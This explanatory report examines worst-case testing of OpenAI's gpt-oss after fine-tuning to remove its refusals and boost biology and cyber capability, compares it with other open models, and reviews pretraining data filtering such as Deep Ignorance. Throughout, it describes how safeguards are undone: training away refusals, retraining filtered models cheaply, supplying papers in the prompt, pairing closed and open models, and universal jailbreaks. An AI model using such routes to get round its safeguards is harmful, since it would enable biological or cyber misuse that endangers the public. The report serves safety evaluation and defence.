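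For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while working on problems, and gave it specialist material that included exercises in correcting protocols. The table shows percentage scores on four tests:

- *Tacit knowledge* has multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn by working in the field.
- *Threat questions* ask for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
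- *Published protocols* asks the model to explain what went wrong in a common laboratory procedure.
- *Private protocols* does the same with procedures that experts wrote down from their own work and that are not online.

| | Tacit knowledge | Threat questions | Published protocols | Private protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Helpful-only | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
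| Helpful-only with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Also trained on biology | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, helpful-only with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Each expert figure is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, except on the threat questions, where OpenAI gives only an approximate baseline. On tacit knowledge, the answers experts chose most often would score 80.

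The released model scored zero on the threat questions because it refused to answer them, while the helpful-only version scored 62.5. Anyone who tested only the released model would have concluded it was useless for this purpose. The questions in the other three tests look harmless, so removing refusals made little difference to those scores.

Browsing and biology training together raised the helpful-only model's scores by about 9 points each on tacit knowledge and threat questions, 6 on published protocols and 2 on private ones. Nearly all of the gain on tacit knowledge came from browsing. Some of these differences may be noise, since Wallace and colleagues warn that margins of error on some tests are several points wide. Still, testing the helpful-only model alone would have understated what an attacker could achieve, but not by much.

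The understatement could be much larger for a developer that publishes a base model. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for an attacker to add. A developer that tuned its base model for a few hundred dollars and tested the result would miss most of what long post-training can add, such as the large gains in programming that Ai2 measured in Olmo 3.

### How the tuned model compared in biology

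OpenAI chose o3, one of its closed models, as the main comparison because it had earlier judged o3 to be below High. The tuned gpt-oss scored well below o3 on both protocol tests and about the same on the other two. On tacit knowledge, gpt-oss is one point ahead of o3 in the paper's text but behind it in the model card, though a gap that small means little.

SecureBio, which also took part in the 2023 hackathon, ran four of its own tests for OpenAI. On average, the tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included trying the model by hand, SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

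The tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model. Wallace and colleagues conclude that it "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. This is consistent with the tests of tacit knowledge and threat questions, where at least one other open model did about as well or better. It is less consistent with the test of troubleshooting private protocols, where even the released gpt-oss beat the best other open model by almost five points, a statistically significant lead. That lead matters because troubleshooting is one of the skills that untrained people lack.

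The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models. The team did no adversarial training on those models, and the versions in the table had no browser. If an attacker had put the same effort into DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, the gap might have shrunk or disappeared.

### Cybersecurity

The team trained the cybersecurity version on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges that were not in its training set, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

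OpenAI also tried the models on five simulated networks, where an attack takes a series of connected steps. No model completed any of them unaided. (The paper implies that hints helped in some cases, but the model card says that no model succeeded even with hints.)

Helpful-only training could not improve these results because the original gpt-oss never refused the tasks. Browsing also contributed little. The tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools, or dropping promising approaches too early, not from gaps in security knowledge. The team tried several other training methods and ways of choosing among attempts, but none added more than four points.

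An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with this formula:

share of challenges solved in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for attempts that resemble each other. If every attempt is independent, α is 1. If the model tends to repeat the same mistake, α is lower and extra attempts help less. For example, with p at 5%, solving 75% of the challenges takes about 27 attempts when α is 1 and about 730 when α is 0.5. (Both values are invented.)

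Fitting the formula to gpt-oss's results gave an estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Needing that many attempts might deter someone attacking a live system, who would probably get caught, but not someone searching published code for flaws on a private machine, who can run hundreds of attempts unnoticed.

### Who decided, and by what standard

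OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. OpenAI published the weights because of this conclusion and the finding that other open models were close to gpt-oss-120b in biology. Wallace and colleagues call the added risk small but describe their measurements as noisy.

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, assessed OpenAI's testing method but not its decision to release the models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It made substantial changes, such as adding training on protocol debugging and creating the test with private protocols.

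METR (2025) submitted 17 of the recommendations and later published an account of its review. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that the decision is holistic. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

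This matters because o3 was already close to OpenAI's High threshold, according to METR. In OpenAI's earlier testing, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one of the four, the test with published protocols. One reviewer recommended dropping that test from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting only imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it supplied a signal no other test did. The results on private protocols support OpenAI's decision, because both o3 and gpt-oss fell short of the experts on those too. But the verdict still depends heavily on whether correcting written protocols is the right way to measure how much a model helps a novice.

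OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, so its judgement was not independent. It still deserves some credit for publishing results that outsiders can criticise, and according to CFG it had delayed the release in July 2025 for additional safety testing.

### A worst case as of August 2025

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during testing. On tacit knowledge, the tuned gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 by seven points but Kimi K2 by only one, so it would have looked more like an advance if OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier. The comparison with o3 was also becoming outdated, since in July OpenAI had started treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

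A model's weights stay the same after release, but the tools used with them improve. Adding a browser raised the helpful-only model's tacit-knowledge score by 8 points. Wallace and colleagues ran their models with fairly simple software and acknowledge that more elaborate systems, in which models divide up a job or check one another's work, might do better. Better supporting software might also prevent many of gpt-oss's cybersecurity failures. In the model card, OpenAI says the cybersecurity scores are probably "lower bounds on model capability", which is in tension with the paper's claim to test the worst case.

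Training data and methods also improve. The team had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on, and it did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. An attacker with more money might go further than the simulated one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, which others could then misuse without a training budget of their own. OpenAI's threat model excludes this case.

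Attackers can also combine models, asking a closed model the questions that look harmless and an open one the questions that the closed model refuses. One reviewer suggested measuring this risk by replacing the closed models' refusals with an open model's answers. OpenAI declined because closed models already answer almost all of its test questions, most of which are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. That is a reasonable objection to the measurement, but the risk remains unmeasured. The threat questions were the only test that closed models refused, and a model that answers them could supply the missing information.

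Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most that someone could get out of o3 with jailbreaks or disguised questions. This assumes that a skilled attacker can already get nearly everything o3 can offer, which may be realistic for some closed models. The Next Web reported that researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, so an open model that can't be patched may still be useful to an attacker for longer.

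Benchmark scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and the 20B version needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so people who lack the hardware for a larger model with the same scores could still use them. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and ease of further tuning among the factors they did not account for.

OpenAI's researchers did foresee that a series of small steps might together reach High capability, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach that level if progress continued. A developer that found this in testing would then have reason not to publish the model, unless it had found a way to stop others from training it for harmful tasks.

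### Open-weight releases in 2026

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the major open-weight releases of 2026 went through a comparable worst-case test. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, notes that public leaderboards show a new model's capabilities within hours, whereas developers measure safety privately, by their own standards, and need not publish the results. CFG likewise finds no shared standards for deciding whether to release weights, and other developers can choose whether to follow OpenAI's method.

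Independent evaluators have reported how two of the strongest Chinese models respond to dangerous tasks. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete its cybersecurity test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

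Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot, was more capable still. The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The benchmark uses 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attack development or offensive operations.

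With models that refuse so little, an attacker can skip the first step of OpenAI's procedure. Testing the released weights measures roughly what a helpful-only version could do in these areas. It doesn't measure what the model could do after training for a particular attack, so Kimi K3's 32.2% is closer to a starting point than to a worst case. In 2025, OpenAI's extra training improved cybersecurity capabilities very little, but that result came from one model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, so it may not hold for others.

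## Deep Ignorance: base models pretrained without hazardous knowledge

OpenAI's extra training removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and outsiders soon did much the same. One response to the argument about open base models is to accept that tuning is cheap and that people can remove refusals, and to change what the base model learns instead. If pretraining supplies the capability, a developer can delete documents on a hazardous subject before pretraining starts, which is called *data filtering*. People can still train the published model never to refuse, but they should get little information from it about that subject.

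In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in which documents the team had removed from the training data.

### Two stages of filtering

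The first stage checked each document against a list of technical terms. To build the list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, extract 6,178 terms from about 15,000 papers in a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. Any document containing fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. This was the case for about 92% of the web documents.

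The second stage was a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents that scored below a threshold went back into the training data.

The *strong filter* skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage of selected material, similar to Olmo 3's midtraining. The *weak filter* did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final one, where it deleted 4.96%.

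Running both filtering stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, but a larger share of GPU time. Filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while pretraining one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours. Some of the H100s used for filtering may have been partly idle, and a developer can reuse the filtered data for later models.

### What the filtered models knew

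O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless themselves but cover subjects close to hazardous ones, such as virology and the history of bioterrorism. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when shown only the answer options, leaving 868.

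Deep Ignorance used a second format that hides the options from the model. The tester checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
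| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but when the options were shown, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The filtered models may have ruled out implausible answers using general biology or patterns in how test questions are written, or they may have learned some of the material from documents the filter missed.

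General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves a model.

However, the unfiltered model had fairly little hazardous knowledge to lose. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger model with far more training, scored 64.6% with the options shown. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 550 billion tokens because of cost. We can't tell from their experiment how much a filter of this quality would remove from a model that learns more from each document.

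### Why tuning can't bring out what a model never learned

Instruction tuning mostly draws out knowledge already in a base model's weights. Its examples contain almost nothing about virology, so they can't teach the model virology facts it lacks. Reinforcement learning can't either, because it needs some correct attempts to reinforce.

To help check whether the filtered model knew the answers but was unused to the test, the team trained it and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after using the word list to remove hazardous biology. If unfamiliarity had been the problem, the filtered model's score should have risen more than the unfiltered model's. Both scores rose by about two points, from 33.9% to 35.8% for the filtered model and from 43.6% to 45.6% for the unfiltered one.

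Deep Ignorance also compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. On direct questions, both worked about equally well. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge did not change. Apparently circuit breaking had only blocked access to knowledge that was still in the weights.

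O'Brien and colleagues did not turn their models into assistants. Rathi and Radford (2026) did so with filtered models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but they removed medicine from the training data because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. After chat training, their largest filtered models followed Alpaca's everyday instructions about as well as an unfiltered model, but another language model judged their answers to common health questions ten times less correct. This is consistent with the reply that a cheaply tuned, refusal-free version of a filtered base model would try to help but would usually be wrong.

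### Documents in the prompt

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which shows that they could still read a technical passage and knew enough biology to find the answer in it.

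Web search does the same thing automatically, as it did for Olmo 3, so a gap in a model's knowledge matters much less if the missing facts are online.

O'Brien and colleagues answer that anyone who can give the model the right paper could also read it, so the model adds little. Critics made the same substitution argument against the hackathon, and the objection about tutoring applies here too. The filter still removes some help, because the user must know which document to look for and gets no warning from the model about problems the document doesn't mention.

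Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using hazardous passages supplied in the prompt, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model on the hazardous subject and then supplied the passages.

### Teaching the missing subject

The most direct way around a filter is to train the model on the kind of material the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same collection of hazardous papers that had supplied the word list. They report that the filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

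Three hundred million tokens is still not much training, about 0.055% of the tokens used in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats 10,000 steps as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance. It estimates that a run of that length takes about 10 hours on an H200, a successor to the H100, and costs around $50. That is less than Stanford paid to train Alpaca, though chips were slower and more expensive then.

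O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think getting good training data would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. An attacker might therefore have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

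How well this protects depends on the subject. The hackathon researchers found their papers on the 1918 virus through a free public database, and the WMDP collection also consists of published papers. Collecting a training set of published knowledge seems to require only patience. Unpublished laboratory experience is much harder to collect, but a model pretrained on public text wouldn't have learned much of it anyway. Filtering probably protects best against people who would download a finished model but never train one. Even that protection disappears if somebody else retrains the model and publishes the result, as Durbin did with Spicyboros.

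### The inference from the virology tuning

The hackathon researchers had said that tuning Spicyboros on virology papers added no appreciable ability. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn wrote that if this was true, the same kind of tuning would not do much for a model released without virology training, and "biotechnology-neutered models are safe for public open-source release". The remark may have been partly a taunt, since 1a3orn doubted the researchers' claim.

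The inference fails because Llama 2's pretraining data had not been filtered for virology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can answer 60 of 100 virology questions and that someone trains it on papers covering mostly those same 60. Its score will barely change because the papers are mostly redundant for it. A model pretrained without any virology might start near zero and learn most of the 60 from the same papers. The first result therefore can't be used to estimate how quickly the second model would learn.

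A careful measurement would have had the same flaw as the researchers' informal impression, because the experiment needs a model that lacks the knowledge. Deep Ignorance supplied one. Its results partly agree with 1a3orn, since a filtered model learns the subject much more slowly than a model with a post-training safeguard recovers it. But they don't show that slow learning makes a model safe, because the training costs only tens of dollars once someone has the papers, and a user can skip it by putting a paper in the prompt.

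### Learning from fragments and from neighbouring subjects

A filter that works on whole documents also misses knowledge scattered through harmless ones. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in them. Their method therefore labels individual tokens, so a document about hospital architecture, for example, stays in the training data, but the model is prevented from learning from its few medical words.

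Articles on related subjects can also contain the knowledge a filter is meant to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Its weak filter deleted the biology articles, and its strong filter also deleted chemistry, medicine and earth science, because those were the most likely to contain biology. Filtering out one subject thoroughly may therefore mean losing several others.

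A capable model might also work out the missing facts. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data, and they list whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data as an open problem. The Deep Ignorance models are a poor test of this because they scored below 45% on MMLU and had no training in long reasoning, so they could not have derived much from first principles. A strong reasoning model trained well on general biology might fill in some of the gaps, though it would have trouble with facts that someone had to discover by experiment.

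### Filtering larger models

The models people worry about have far more than 6.9 billion parameters, so it matters whether filtering gets weaker or stronger as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that it gets stronger. They measured how much computation an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. For their largest models, it needed about 1/30 of the computation used with document filtering and 1/7,000 of that used with token filtering.

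Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in *protein language models*, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As model size increased, a filtered series improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered series on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

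The filter worked unevenly across virus families, though. At 3 billion parameters, it clearly lowered the mutation scores only for retroviruses, and it made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.

It was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the most expensive case cost between $47 and $79. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters multiplied the cost by three to six, roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued, retraining a model a hundred times larger would cost several thousand dollars, far less than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's simulated attacker. That is a long extrapolation, and protein models may not be a good guide to language models.

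Some newer methods do more during pretraining than delete data. *Beyond Data Filtering* confines knowledge of a subject to a small part of the network, which the developer then removes. The resulting model resisted retraining better than a strictly filtered one, but only for the first 150 steps, or about 39 million tokens. *DETER* (2026) suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining. Undoing this took substantially more training on medical text than undoing document or token filtering, and the advantage over token filtering widened sharply at 521 million parameters. All of these models are small, and none of the experiments used dangerous knowledge.

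### What the laboratories do

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories already do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what developers had said about their filtering by August 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or whether it had worked.

In the most discussed case, OpenAI filtered hazardous documents out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case testing as evidence that the filter was ineffective. After OpenAI trained away the model's refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as DeepSeek R1 on the test of tacit knowledge. Casper and colleagues infer that filtering can work but depends on how the developer does it. They add that close comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data developers filtered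 and how much computing they used to do it.

Developers of biological models have relied on filtering more openly. Evo 2 is trained on genomes, and its developers excluded those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues report that other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its abilities that could be used for harm.

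Filtering virology out of a model's pretraining data protects little if a rival publishes an equally capable model trained with it, just as withholding a model does. The benefit depends on most developers of leading open models filtering their data too.

### The loss to ordinary biology

The word list in Deep Ignorance flags any document that contains any two of its terms, which include "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). Many articles about vaccines or birth defects would contain two. In a test on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter therefore deleted a lot of harmless text, a tradeoff O'Brien and colleagues made deliberately to avoid missing hazardous documents.

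General tests don't show this loss well. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but most of MMLU's questions are about subjects like law and history. A vaccine researcher asking the model about viruses would notice a much bigger difference, because the filter was built to remove much of what that researcher needs. A better classifier can keep the article on blood cells, but it can't separate protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge when both are in the same paper.

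Token filtering reduces the loss of knowledge in neighbouring fields. At the same level of medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford's models predicted biology papers better with token filtering than with document filtering. Researchers can also restore the knowledge they need by supplying papers in the prompt or fine-tuning on their own field, but both methods work just as well for an attacker.

A company that keeps its weights private can do better by letting only trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of the missing material. If a method confines a subject to one part of the network, the developer can do something similar by giving vetted customers the complete model and publishing a version without that part.

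### Why filtering suits facts better than skills

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from *propensities*, which are behavioural tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. Specialised facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't easily guess them. A propensity doesn't depend on particular facts, and a few examples can bring it out. The team attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that others had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to steer into misbehaviour with examples in the prompt.

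Filtering has a related problem in coding and cybersecurity, because attacking a computer system takes mostly ordinary skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing where it fails and writing a program to test an idea. Models learn these skills from millions of harmless documents, and a model without the skills would be useless to programmers. Deleting articles on hacking would remove some terminology and known techniques, but missing knowledge of this kind was not the main cause of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

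Defenders also need the same knowledge as attackers, since a programmer has to recognise a flaw to fix it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering.

An attacker can also teach these skills through reinforcement learning, without any of the deleted documents. Reinforcement learning requires a way to check each attempt, and a computer can check whether a program runs or a break-in succeeded. A model that can already program will solve some easy exercises by chance, which gives the training successes to reinforce. In biology, checking an attempt usually requires a laboratory experiment that takes days.
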